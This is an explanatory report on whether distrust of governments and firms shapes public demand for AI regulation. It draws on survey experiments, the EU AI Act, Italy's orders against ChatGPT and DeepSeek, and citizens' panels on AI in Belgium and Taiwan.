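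Pinotti also found that distrust of other people raises the demand for regulation more in countries with an efficient bureaucracy. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that people will settle for corrupt officials. It suggests that people who fear being cheated are more likely to turn to the state if they think it can deal with cheats.

### Trusting the state enough to let it act

The opposing theory is that distrust reduces support for government action. The American political scientist Marc Hetherington argued in *Why Trust Matters* (2005) that falling trust in the US government had weakened support for liberal policies, especially programmes that asked people to make sacrifices for others, such as aid to the poor. Trust mattered much less for programmes from which nearly everyone expected to benefit. A person may want less poverty but oppose a new programme because they expect the government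 to waste the money.

The sociologist Stefan Svallfors found something similar in a 2013 study of 29 European countries. People who considered their public authorities fair and efficient were more willing to support higher taxes and social spending. People who favoured equality also wanted more spending than those who didn't in countries with good institutions, but the two groups differed little where institutions were poor.

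Voters who support higher taxes have to give the state more of their own money, but voters who support audits of hiring software may assume that the software companies will pay. If Hetherington is right that trust matters when people have to make a sacrifice, it should matter less for AI regulation, at least until people start to think that the rules will take away a cheap service or a job. This inference comes from research on welfare, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI.

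Carlin, Dorobantu and Viswanathan (2008) built a model of markets in which which theory applies depends on the value of social capital, roughly the benefit people get from dealing with each other honestly. Regulation and trust replace each other when that value is high, but may go together when it is low.

In *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, Pitlik and Kouba (2015) point out that people who distrust strangers tend to distrust the government and large companies too. A person who expects everyone to cheat has little reason to prefer officials to business owners. Using data on more than 100,000 people in 37 countries, Pitlik and Kouba found that the effect of social trust on support for government intervention depends on how much confidence people have in the state and in companies.

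Distrust may also make people more likely to want either a great deal of government intervention or almost none. Pitlik and Rode (2019), in *Radical Distrust*, studied up to 190,000 people in 68 democracies and found that those who trust others hold more moderate views on intervention. A comparison of averages could miss this pattern because the two extremes would cancel out.

### Whom people distrust

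Much of the disagreement between the theories arises because they concern distrust of different groups. Aghion and colleagues mostly measured distrust of strangers and companies, whom regulation restrains. Hetherington and Svallfors studied attitudes to the state, which regulates them. Both could be right, since people might want more rules when they distrust companies and fewer when they distrust the government.

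The table shows what this would mean for someone choosing between AI rules written by the government and AI rules written by technology firms.

| | Trusts the government | Distrusts the government |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts technology firms | Would accept either | Prefers firms |
| Distrusts technology firms | Prefers the government | Prefers whichever seems less bad |

The theories disagree only about people who distrust both firms and the government. Aghion and colleagues would expect them to support regulation, because even a corrupt official makes it harder for a dishonest firm to do harm. Under the opposing theory, they would be reluctant to give the government more power. Many people probably distrust both, because people who trust one institution tend to trust others.

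### A test on AI in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States how they wanted AI regulated. A polling company ran the survey online in December 2025, with at least 2,000 respondents in each country.

The main part was a conjoint experiment, a method that asks people to choose between packages of features instead of rating each feature separately. Every respondent saw nine pairs of invented proposals: three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Each proposal had three features, which a computer set at random:

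- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Respondents picked the proposal they preferred in each pair, then rated both from 1 to 7. The features were assigned at random, so proposals aimed at safety and proposals aimed at innovation were otherwise the same on average. If people chose the safety proposals more often, the purpose must be the reason.

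People preferred proposals that aimed at safety to those that aimed at innovation by 12 percentage points, choosing about 56% of the former and 44% of the latter. This gap understates the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so it couldn't affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, these figures imply that people chose safety about 61% of the time. Preferring safety as a goal doesn't necessarily mean preferring strict rules in advance. People preferred government to firms by only about 3 points, and international to national rules by about the same amount.

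Before the experiment, respondents also rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average was 5.3 overall and above the midpoint in every country.

| Country | Support for regulating AI (1 to 7) | Preference for safety over innovation (points) | Preference for government over firms (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.6 | 1 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 5.5 | 22 | 5 |
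| United States | 5.4 | 17 | 3 |
| Germany | 5.3 | 21 | 6 |
| Brazil | 5.3 | 9 | −3 |
| South Africa | 5.1 | 14 | −3 |
| India | 4.8 | 3 | 2 |

A negative number means people preferred firms. The preferences for safety in China and India could be due to chance, as could the results for South Africa and India on who should make the rules.

#### Trust and the wish for regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high trust in their government scored 0.12 points higher on support for regulation than people with low trust, controlling for country, age, education, income, ideology and views of AI. The difference is not statistically significant, and the plausible range of about −0.03 to 0.28 rules out a large effect in either direction. For comparison, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as an opportunity. Trust in technology firms also made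 no significant difference.

The calculation could hide an effect of the kind Aghion and colleagues describe, even though it might seem to refute them. Distrustful people may want regulation because they think AI is risky, and Lundgren and Tallberg did find that people who distrust the government or technology firms tend to see AI as riskier. If this perceived risk is why they want regulation, comparing only people who see the same amount of risk would remove part of the effect of distrust.

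The simple correlations, which don't control for other factors, don't support this explanation. Support for regulation has a correlation of 0.06 with trust in government and 0.04 with trust in technology firms. Both are close to zero and slightly positive, but they should be negative if the explanation is right. However, they combine people from all seven countries, so differences between countries could be hiding a negative relationship within each country.

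Aghion and colleagues' theory is mainly about trust in other people. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked about this kind of trust but report no result for it, so the most direct test of the theory on AI has yet to appear.

#### Trust and the choice of rule-maker

Trust seems to affect who people think should write the rules more than whether they want rules. People with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred it to firms as the rule-maker. This preference was weaker among people with more confidence in technology companies, though even they slightly favored the government. Both results fit the idea that people compare the two institutions. Trust's stronger effect on this choice could also explain why it has such a weak effect on support for regulation, since someone who distrusts the government can still want AI regulated by someone else.

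These trust results are exploratory. None of the main hypotheses that Lundgren and Tallberg registered in advance concerned trust, and they warn that they made many such comparisons, some of which could show a difference by chance. The experiment also randomised the proposals, not people's trust, so trusting people may prefer the government for some other reason. Respondents answered the trust questions after making their choices, so those who had just chosen government rules several times might have felt some pressure to express confidence in the government.

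Differences between countries could also produce the pattern. Lundgren and Tallberg divided respondents into a more trusting and a less trusting half. Chinese respondents had by far the strongest preference for government. If a large share of them fell in the more trusting half, that half would lean towards government even if trust made no difference within any country.

Brazil and South Africa offer some support for the theory that people must trust the state before they let it act. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people there are more open to rules made by firms because their states are less well equipped to govern complex technologies. But this openness appeared only for AI in the workplace, not for policing or warfare. People who simply thought their state incompetent should have doubted it in all three areas. People in these countries may instead see workplace software as a matter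 for companies, and policing and war as matters for the state.

### What other surveys add

Few other surveys can be used to check these results, because most measure either trust or the demand for regulation, but not both. The Pew and Ipsos polls measured trust but not how much regulation people want. The German survey behind *Understanding support for AI regulation* measured support for legal requirements for AI among 1,506 people in June 2023, but it included no question about trust in government.

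The German survey casts doubt on Lundgren and Tallberg's finding that left-right ideology has no effect on support for regulation. In Germany, support depended strongly on political orientation, as well as on whether people considered the EU's planned AI rules adequate. The surveys measured politics differently. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about incomes, ownership and welfare, while the German survey asked how people intended to vote. A voter may follow a party's position on AI without sharing its views on public ownership.

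Combining surveys allows a rough comparison between countries. In both the Pew and Ipsos polls, trust in AI regulation was higher in India than in Germany, and lower still in the United Kingdom and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg found the least support for regulation in India, more in Germany, and more still in the United Kingdom and the United States. The two less trusting countries want more regulation, as Aghion and colleagues would predict, even though trust in government made no clear difference among individuals.

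India may be a special case, however, because awareness of AI was low there in Pew's poll. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who know more about AI favour regulating it more. Support for regulation in the other three countries differs by less than a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale.

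## Whether distrust leads to precautionary rules

Distrust could produce precautionary rules through the public or through lawmakers. People who distrust regulators may judge a technology to be riskier and want politicians to restrict it. Lawmakers may expect a regulator to be weak or too close to industry, and so write fixed bans that leave it little discretion. Food safety in Europe offers some support for both explanations. The EU's AI Act offers much less, because other motives explain its bans at least as well.

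### From distrust to fear, and from fear to rules

Public distrust produces a strict law only if it makes a technology seem riskier, people who see more risk want more done about it, and politicians respond. Viklund (2003), in *Risk Policy*, tested the first two steps using 1996 surveys from Sweden, Spain, France and the United Kingdom. People rated a long list of risks, from nuclear waste to everyday hazards, on a scale up to 7. Except in France, they also answered 42 questions about whether politicians, companies and other people are honest and reliable ("general trust"). Separate questions measured how much they trusted the authorities to protect them from particular risks.

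| Country | Average perceived risk | Correlation of perceived risk with general trust | Correlation of perceived risk with trust in the authorities' protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 3.01 | −0.33 | −0.23 |
| United Kingdom | 3.22 | −0.45 | −0.32 |
| Spain | 4.12 | −0.23 | about 0 |
| France | 4.49 | – | −0.17 |

The negative correlations mean that less trusting people saw more risk. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in perceived risk between people that trust can account for, which for general trust is about 20% in the United Kingdom, 11% in Sweden and 5% in Spain. Viklund concludes that trust helps explain perceived risk, but much less than researchers often claim. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since someone frightened of nuclear waste may come to distrust the officials who permit it.

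The link from distrust to rules is weaker still. Viklund found that the correlation between trust and how much people wanted the authorities to reduce risks was close to zero in Sweden and Spain and only about 0.2 in the United Kingdom. People in these three countries and France demanded about the same amount of protection, although the French and Spanish saw far more danger than the Swedes and British. Lundgren and Tallberg found much the same pattern for AI, perhaps because people who fear a technology but distrust the authorities see little point in asking them for help.

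Trust also explains little of the difference in perceived risk between countries. The British trusted their authorities least to protect them, by a small margin, yet they saw much less risk than the French or Spanish. Even the most trusting people in France and Spain saw more risk than the least trusting people in Sweden.

Trust might matter more than usual for AI. Viklund found that trust in the authorities accounted for 12% of the variation in how Swedes saw their personal risk from nuclear radiation, but only 2% or 3% for other risks. Part of the reason may be that people knew little about nuclear power and had to rely on experts, as most people do with AI. However, Viklund also describes work by the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg suggesting that people can consider experts honest and competent but still think a risk is high, because they believe science has limits. A job applicant might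 trust the labour inspectorate completely and still doubt that anybody can tell why a hiring model rejected them. A later review, *Trust and Risk Perception* (Siegrist, 2019), argues that the form of trust people rely on also matters.

These surveys are old, and only about 250 British people answered the general trust questions. Their timing may also have made the British results unusual. Viklund's main data date from just after the tenth anniversary of the Chernobyl accident, in April 1996. In March, the British government had admitted that a cattle disease it had played down for years was probably killing people.

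### When a ban is better than an inspector

Distrust could lead lawmakers to adopt precautionary rules even if the public isn't afraid. For this explanation to hold, lawmakers must expect poor enforcement, care about the result, and believe that a ban will work better than a regulator's judgement. The last condition is harder to meet than it seems, because the same ineffective inspectors usually have to enforce the ban.

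Suppose that employers can buy 100 hiring tools. Eighty are sound, and each is worth €1 million a year to employers and applicants. The other 20 discriminate, and each does €10 million of harm. If inspectors approve all the sound tools but miss a share *m* of the bad ones, the yearly result in millions of euros is:

80 − 200*m*

A ban on all hiring tools gives up the €80 million. If a share *v* of the bad sellers ignore it, the result is:

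−200*v*

The ban is therefore better only if *m* − *v* is greater than 0.4. If inspectors miss 70% of bad tools and 10% of bad sellers ignore a ban, case-by-case approval loses €60 million and the ban loses €20 million. But if half of bad sellers ignore it, the ban loses €100 million. For lawmakers who distrust their inspectors, a ban makes sense only when it is much easier to enforce than a standard, for instance because anyone can see that a company is using a forbidden tool.

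Whether a ban is better also depends on how much harm each bad tool does. At €30 million per tool, the ban would be better whenever *m* − *v* was above about 0.13. At €3 million, it would never be better, however bad the inspectors were. Distrust of enforcement should thus lead to bans mainly on dangerous products with few legitimate uses. Lawmakers who trust their inspectors would probably ban many of those products too, which makes the idea harder to test.

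Distrust of a regulator may not lead lawmakers to pass a ban. If an industry has captured the regulator, it may also have enough influence in parliament to block one. A ban can also leave room for discretion, because somebody has to interpret its wording to decide what it covers.

### Mad cow disease and modified crops

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread among British cattle in the 1980s through feed made from the remains of other cattle. Ministers insisted for years that beef was safe. In March 1996, they announced that BSE had probably given ten people a fatal brain disease.

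The rules that followed look like those lawmakers would write if they no longer trusted inspectors. British slaughterhouses had been required since 1989 to remove the most dangerous organs, and many had done it badly. After the 1996 announcement, the government's scientific advisers recommended that licensed plants cut the meat of older cattle off the bone under supervision. Ministers went further and kept almost all cattle over 30 months old out of the food supply. An age limit depends less on the skill and honesty of the people in the slaughterhouse. But ministers also had to win back frightened shoppers, so the rule also supports the explanation based on public fear.

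Animal feed is a clearer case. In 1994, the EU banned feeding meat and bone meal from mammals to cattle and sheep, but feed mills continued to mix up their ingredients and new cases of BSE kept appearing. From January 2001, the EU banned nearly all processed animal protein in feed for every kind of farmed animal, including pigs and chickens. It let some of this protein back into fish feed in 2013 and into pig and poultry feed in 2021, when laboratories had better tests for telling species' proteins apart. This suggests the ban was strict because even honest inspectors could not check the narrower rule, since they could not see which animal the protein came from. Distrust of inspectors may also have contributed.

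Ragnar Löfstedt, a specialist in risk communication, gave BSE a larger role in *Risk Management in Post-Trust Societies* (2005). Löfstedt argues that, because of a series of scandals, European officials could no longer settle a risk privately with industry and expect the public to accept their word. The case of genetically modified food seems to fit this argument. The first large shipments of modified soya reached Europe in late 1996, within months of the BSE announcement. In 1999, five governments said they would block new approvals until the EU tightened its rules, and the EU approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004.

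The five governments were those of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg. These do not all look like distrustful countries, since Danes are among the most trusting people in Europe. The United Kingdom, where the BSE scandal began, was not one of the five. Austria banned a modified maize in 1997, four years before it found its first case of BSE. British news may have alarmed Austrians, but the cause would then be a foreign scandal rather than Austria's level of trust in its own institutions.

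The EU's regulation of genetically modified food also offers little support for the idea that lawmakers write bans to avoid relying on regulators. The EU blocked approvals by refusing to use its existing case-by-case procedure. When it rewrote the law in 2003, it kept case-by-case approval and added stricter labelling and a scientific review by a new food safety agency.

### Whether Europe is more cautious overall

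If scandals in the 1990s made Europeans distrustful and distrust made their laws precautionary, European rules should have become stricter than American ones around that time. In *The Politics of Precaution*, a history of health, safety and environmental rules, the political scientist David Vogel argues that they did. He finds that American rules were generally stricter between 1960 and 1990, and that European rules have generally been stricter since. He attributes the change partly to failures such as BSE, but also to public pressure more generally and to the preferences of the politicians in power.

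The American evidence only partly supports an explanation based on trust. Americans' trust in their institutions fell sharply between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, when the country was passing many of its strictest environmental laws. That timing is consistent with distrust leading to stricter rules, but American rules did not stay ahead after 1990, even though trust was low.

A bigger problem is that the change Vogel describes may be small. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, suspected that earlier studies had drawn broad conclusions from a few famous disputes. They collected 2,878 risks from published lists and picked 100 at random. For each risk, they scored each year from 1970 to 2004 +1 if Europe had the stricter rule, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if the two were equally strict or they couldn't tell.

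The average over the whole period was almost exactly zero. Europe became relatively stricter after about 1990, but by 2004 its lead was less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. Europe had become relatively stricter on 21 of the risks and the United States on 14. Most of the others showed no change, and some went back and forth. Hammitt and colleagues suggest that the small American decline occurred because Democrats and Republicans in Congress stopped voting together on environmental laws, a cause unrelated to trust.

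The method Hammitt and colleagues used has a serious weakness as a test of Vogel's argument, because it gives trivial risks as much weight as major ones. Europe could be much more cautious about the few controversial technologies without noticeably changing the average. Hammitt and colleagues also scored the rules governments announced and ignored enforcement, but this matters less here because both explanations concern how lawmakers write rules.

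The United States was sometimes more cautious than Europe, even about BSE. In 1999, the US Food and Drug Administration told blood banks to turn away donors who had spent six months or more in the United Kingdom between 1980 and 1996, in case they were carrying the human form of the disease. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, considered five explanations for such differences, including public perceptions of risk, protection of domestic industry and legal systems. None fully explained the pattern, and they concluded that the particular risk matters more than the country's general approach. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, summarise a later book of the same name, edited by Wiener and three colleagues. Its similar conclusion was that claims of a more precautionary Europe rest largely on stereotypes.

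A country's level of trust could still matter for a technology that is new, frightening and hard to check, and AI may be one.

### What the EU's AI Act bans and when

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk and has separate rules for general-purpose models. In July 2026, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed some of the Act's main requirements. The table shows the Act's status in December 2026, using dates from *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley.

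| Category | Examples | What the Act requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring; software that reads employees' emotions | A ban, with some exceptions | Since 2 February 2025 |
| High risk | Software for recruitment, education, credit or policing | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and an assessment before sale | From 2 December 2027 (2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and medical devices) |
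| Limited risk | Chatbots; deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Since 2 August 2026 for new systems |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Almost nothing new | – |
| General-purpose models | The models behind chatbots | Documentation and a copyright policy, plus safety duties for the most capable | Since 2 August 2025 |

The original bans also cover AI that manipulates people into harming themselves, AI that exploits people's age or disability, and face databases built by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet. They also forbid predicting that someone will commit a crime based purely on their personality or profile, and using biometric data to sort people by race or religion. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. On 2 December 2026, the EU added a ban on AI that makes child sexual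 abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

The EU's AI Act is precautionary, but less so in practice than on paper. Software that ranks job applicants was supposed to meet the high-risk requirements from August 2026, but the EU gave its makers another 16 months because the technical standards that explain how to comply weren't ready. This shortage of state capacity has delayed the pre-release checks that make the Act precautionary for most employers and applicants.

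### Looking for distrust in the legislative record

The Act's official documents often mention trust, but they usually mean trust in AI. In a 2020 policy paper, the European Commission argued that lack of trust was holding back the use of AI, and proposed regulation as part of the solution. It still says that the Act and its related policies protect safety and fundamental rights while also increasing AI use, investment and innovation. National leaders had similarly called in October 2020 for more investment in AI and a clear, objective definition of high-risk systems, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence*.

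Howell (2025), in *WEIRD Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether people in rich democracies have become so wary of new technology that they need to see it regulated before they will use it. If so, strict rules might result from distrust of the technology. But regulation would reassure people only if they trusted the regulator, which is nearly the opposite of the idea that low institutional trust produces strict rules.

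The Act's legal basis seems to be only weak evidence that market-building was the motive. Both the original Act and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cite Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which allows common rules for the single market. The EU can pass laws only where its treaties give it the power, so its lawyers would have needed an article like this whatever the politicians wanted.

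Distrust is most likely to show in the Act's bans, because several restrict the state. In 2023, the European Parliament voted to ban live facial recognition in public places completely, while national governments insisted on exceptions for the police. Members would have voted for a complete ban if they expected the police to abuse any exception, but also if they thought constant identification violates people's rights even when the police behave perfectly. The Act's text gives the second reason, describing the banned practices as contrary to human dignity, equality and fundamental rights. Any distrust also had limits, since the Act exempts systems made only for military, defence or national security purposes.

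Other provisions make it hard to believe that lawmakers expected bad enforcement. The Act lets most makers of high-risk systems assess their own products, which would be an odd choice if lawmakers expected firms to cheat and inspectors to miss it. The new ban on sexual images also leaves a lot to judgement, which suggests that lawmakers weren't trying to keep decisions away from officials. As Cooley explains, a general image generator breaks the ban only if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company has not taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures.

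The 2026 amendments contain one small sign of suspicion. The Commission had proposed ending the requirement that companies register systems they themselves judge exempt from the high-risk rules. Parliament and the national governments kept the requirement but simplified the procedure. They were evidently unwilling to take companies entirely at their word, but this is distrust of companies, not of public institutions.

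National positions don't follow trust either. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the large models that underlie other AI systems, and proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Yet in Pew's poll less than two years later, Germans trusted their own country to regulate AI far more than Italians did. France and Germany had young AI companies to protect, which probably influenced their position more than trust did.

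This evidence does not rule out an effect of distrust. Politicians rarely say in public that they expect their own inspectors to fail, and a belief that everyone shares may not come up in debate. Better evidence of an effect would be an amendment that replaced the regulators' discretion in an early draft with a ban because its supporters doubted the regulators. The bans on police uses of AI come closest, but respect for rights explains them equally well.

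### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

EU countries share the same data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so differences in how they use it can't come from its text. In Italy, for example, most people do not trust the national government, and the data protection authority, the Garante, was the first in Europe to force ChatGPT offline.

On 30 March 2023, the Garante ordered OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, report that the authority acted after heavy media coverage and a leak of users' data. It found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, gave out inaccurate personal information, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT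 in Italy.

The Garante's order against ChatGPT was precautionary in that it came before the investigation had finished, but it was short-lived and conditional. In *ChatGPT* (Garante Privacy, 2023), the authority promised to suspend the order if OpenAI published a clear notice, asked users their age, let people object to the use of their data, and made a few other changes by 30 April. ChatGPT was available again on 28 April.

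The Garante treated DeepSeek's chatbot similarly in January 2025. It had asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot for information, and they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority considered this reply "entirely unsatisfactory", according to Garante Privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), and restricted the service the same day. Most regulators, whether or not the public trusted them, would find it hard to ignore a company that denied their authority.

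The orders give only limited support to the idea that low-trust countries are more precautionary. Until OpenAI had a recognised European base, any national authority in the EU could have acted against it, and only Italy's blocked ChatGPT. But in Pew's poll, Greeks trusted their country's AI regulation even less than Italians trusted theirs, and Greece's authority did not block ChatGPT.

The orders also fit neither explanation of how distrust leads to precautionary rules. No parliament bound the regulator with a fixed rule, and the Garante used its discretion to the full. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) records that its president adopted the ChatGPT order alone, under an emergency procedure. The authority may have been responding to public alarm, since it acted at the height of the media coverage, though it mentioned neither trust nor opinion polls. Its habit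 of enforcement is at least as plausible a cause, since it had already penalised the food delivery company Deliveroo in 2021 and the facial recognition company Clearview AI in 2022.

The Garante remained assertive after the emergency. When Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, other national authorities handed their files to Ireland. The Garante kept the part of its case that concerned earlier conduct, and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. In March 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the fine because the case belonged in Ireland, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law (ADVANT Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026).

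South Korea, where a majority trusts the national government, also restricted DeepSeek. In February 2025, about two weeks after the Italian order, the country's data protection authority had the app removed from local app stores until the company improved its handling of personal data.

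## Whether distrust leads to public participation

People who don't trust officials to oversee AI might want a say in it, and governments that know the public distrusts them might offer one. These claims are separate, because the public could want citizens' panels on hiring software and never get them, and a ministry could run a consultation hardly anyone asked for. There is reasonable evidence that some kinds of distrust make people want more power for ordinary citizens, though none of it concerns AI. It is much less clear that distrust makes governments share power, because governments of all kinds have given the public very little influence over AI policy.

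### What distrustful people want

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot, who hear evidence on a question, discuss it and make recommendations. In *Public support for deliberative citizens' assemblies selected through sortition*, Pilet, Bol and colleagues (2023) asked 15,406 adults in 15 Western European countries about a version that would make decisions in place of politicians. Average support was 4.32 on a scale from 0 (a very bad idea) to 10 (a very good one). About 18% chose 0 and 6% chose 10. Support would probably have been higher if the assembly had only given advice, as most real ones do.

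Support for assemblies depended strongly on what people thought of those in power. Pilet and colleagues measured these opinions on a scale from 1 to 4, using the statements that a few big interests run the government for themselves and that officials try to improve people's lives. Each additional point of goodwill towards elites went with 0.66 points less support for assemblies. The most hostile people therefore supported assemblies by about two points more than the least hostile, after allowing for education, income, political views and country. Satisfaction with how democracy works made almost no difference. The belief that the people in charge are selfish seems to matter more, and it is closer to distrust than to general disappointment.

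Support was also higher among people with less education and among those who find politics too complicated. This goes against the common worry that assemblies appeal mainly to educated people who are already active in politics.

The pattern is much weaker between countries. Danes and Norwegians, who are unusually trusting, were among the least enthusiastic, as one would expect if distrust creates demand for participation. But Italians were also slightly less keen than most, and support was similar almost everywhere else. French-speaking Belgians were the most supportive.

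Some of the support for assemblies came from people who expected to get the outcome they wanted. Pilet and colleagues told a random half of respondents how many of their compatriots shared their views on European integration, social benefits and immigration. Among those who were told, people in the majority were more willing to let an assembly decide. Someone who wants a ban on automated hiring might therefore support an assembly at first but turn against it if it recommends something else.

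### Stealth democracy

The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that reformers misread public anger. Using a national survey and focus groups, they concluded that most Americans dislike political debate, see compromise as a sign of weak principles and do not much want to take part more often. People are angry because they suspect that politicians are enriching themselves or their friends. They would happily ignore politics if they were sure that decision-makers had nothing to gain from their decisions. Some would hand those decisions to business people or independent experts.

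On this view, someone who distrusts the labour inspectorate wants an inspector whom employers can't bribe, not three weekends of discussion about audit criteria for hiring software.

Michael Neblo and colleagues disputed this in 2010. They offered Americans a real chance to discuss policy online with their member of Congress, and found that many people who avoid ordinary politics were willing to take part. They suggested that people stay away because they find politics corrupt, not because they dislike discussion. In a 2013 study, Paul Webb found two kinds of disaffected citizen in Britain. "Dissatisfied democrats" were keen on most forms of participation, while "stealth democrats" were much less keen, although they liked referendums.

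The European results fit stealth democracy better than they first seem to. Pilet and colleagues asked whether other people, chosen by lot, should replace politicians, not whether respondents wanted to take part themselves. An assembly of a hundred people requires no effort from anyone else, and its members do not have to win re-election or please donors. People who do not want to be involved in politics could therefore support one for the reasons Hibbing and Theiss-Morse describe. That would also explain why people who find politics too complicated like the idea.

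Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on AI. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment included only governments and technology firms as rule-makers, so people who distrusted both could not ask for a citizens' panel.

### What governments have offered

In *Missing Persons*, Aaronson and Zable (2023) examined how governments consulted the public on their national AI strategies. They looked for a single official strategy from each of 68 countries and the European Union. Where a government had involved the public, they used official documents, websites and letters to the responsible agencies to determine who took part, what information people received, and whether the government showed that it had used their comments.

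By October 2022, 43 of the 69 countries had an AI strategy. Eighteen had tried to involve their citizens in writing it, and 13 of these had opened comments to everyone. Only four, Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay, gave evidence that comments had affected the text.

Even that evidence varies in quality. Chile added new objectives, including some on personal data, and published a report explaining the changes. In Uruguay, an official replied to every comment and described how the government would use it. The United States added a goal of expanding partnerships between government and business, which may not be what most citizens wanted. Germany consulted only organisations and summarised their views at length. Aaronson and Zable infer from this that those views had some influence.

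Few people took part. Uruguay received 28 comments, the United States 46 responses and Norway 51. India, Indonesia, Jordan and Peru asked for comments only after they had finished their strategies. Aaronson and Zable rated each government on a standard scale of participation, from informing people to letting them decide. Only Chile reached the middle of the scale, where officials work with the public throughout, and no country rated higher.

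The four countries that showed some response to public input look fairly distrustful, though none of the three main trust surveys covers Uruguay. Most Chileans and Germans do not report trust in their national government, and Americans reported the least trust in the Ipsos poll on AI regulation. Norway and Australia, two high-trust countries, consulted the public but did not show that doing so changed anything. Indians and Indonesians trust their governments to regulate AI, and could comment only when it was too late.

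But this pattern could easily be a coincidence. Peruvians, who have very little confidence in their government, also commented too late, and France, Italy and Poland consulted the public without showing that it had any effect. The strategies are several years older than the 2025 trust surveys. Chile was rewriting its constitution after mass protests when it prepared its strategy, so the political crisis may have mattered more than its usual level of trust.

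Trust might make people more likely to respond to a public consultation, even if it doesn't make governments more likely to hold one. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three later consultations on AI risks and policy. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. That is about 19 per million people in Australia, but only one or two per million in the United States and Colombia. Trust may have little to do with the difference, because Australia also ran round tables and a virtual town hall, while the American consultation covered only models that anyone can download.

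The people who responded to the consultations were unrepresentative of the public in all three countries. In Colombia, 58% of the responses came from academia and only one came from someone classed simply as an individual. Aaronson and Moreno found that officials did little to publicise the consultations and showed little sign of responding to what they heard.

### Belgium's citizens' panel

Choosing participants by lot is one way to avoid hearing only from insiders. When Belgium chaired the meetings of EU ministers in the first half of 2024, its foreign ministry recruited 60 randomly selected residents to discuss AI. According to Press Club Brussels, they met over three weekends between February and April. The Belgian Federal Government's report describes an oversight committee and surveys of the participants' attitudes to AI and democracy before and after the panel.

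The panel was asked what part the EU should play in the future of AI. Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) reports that the panel's members agreed on nine messages, the first being that AI should help workers rather than replace them. They also worried about deepfakes and about AI's effect on the environment, which the organisers thought EU policy did not cover well enough.

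Belgium's foreign ministry said the panel's vision would inform the policies of the European Commission and the Belgian government. The panel's conclusions came too late to affect the AI Act. Negotiators had settled the substance of the law in December 2023, before the panel first met. Ministers gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, and the panel presented its conclusions four days later.

Distrust is one possible reason for the Belgian panel. Belgium is not one of the eight countries where the OECD found that most people trust the national government, and many Belgians like the idea of citizens' assemblies. Another possible reason is experience. Belgium had held many such exercises, and the ministry had already run one in 2021 on how citizens engage with the EU. Citizens' assemblies also take place in high-trust countries. In 2025, the EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss university, organised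 one on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, starting from 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Because a university ran it, it is weak evidence of what Swiss politicians would choose.

### Taiwan's online deliberations

Taiwan has the clearest link between a crisis of trust and new forms of participation. In 2014, students occupied its parliament to stop a trade agreement with China that they thought the government was pushing through without proper scrutiny. Afterwards, civic-minded programmers worked with the government to create vTaiwan, a process for discussing new laws online. It uses Polis, software that lets people vote on short statements written by other participants and looks for statements that otherwise opposed groups both support. *AI-Voyager* (2026), a paper about a tool for commenting on AI laws, describes Polis as mapping groups of opinion to bring out consensus.

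Taiwan's digital ministry later applied similar ideas to AI. In March 2024, it texted about 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers to ask how to deal with false information online. Scam advertisements that used AI to imitate famous people were a particular concern. From the volunteers, the ministry selected a group of about 450 that resembled the population. They spent a day in small online discussions moderated by software, and strongly supported requiring platforms to check who was paying for advertisements.

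In July 2024, Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify advertisers and can make them liable for victims' losses if they fail to act. Of the processes described here, the deliberation comes closest to changing a law. But the government was already under pressure over rising fraud and might have proposed the same rules anyway. The deliberation also dealt with one misuse of AI, not the oversight of AI in general.

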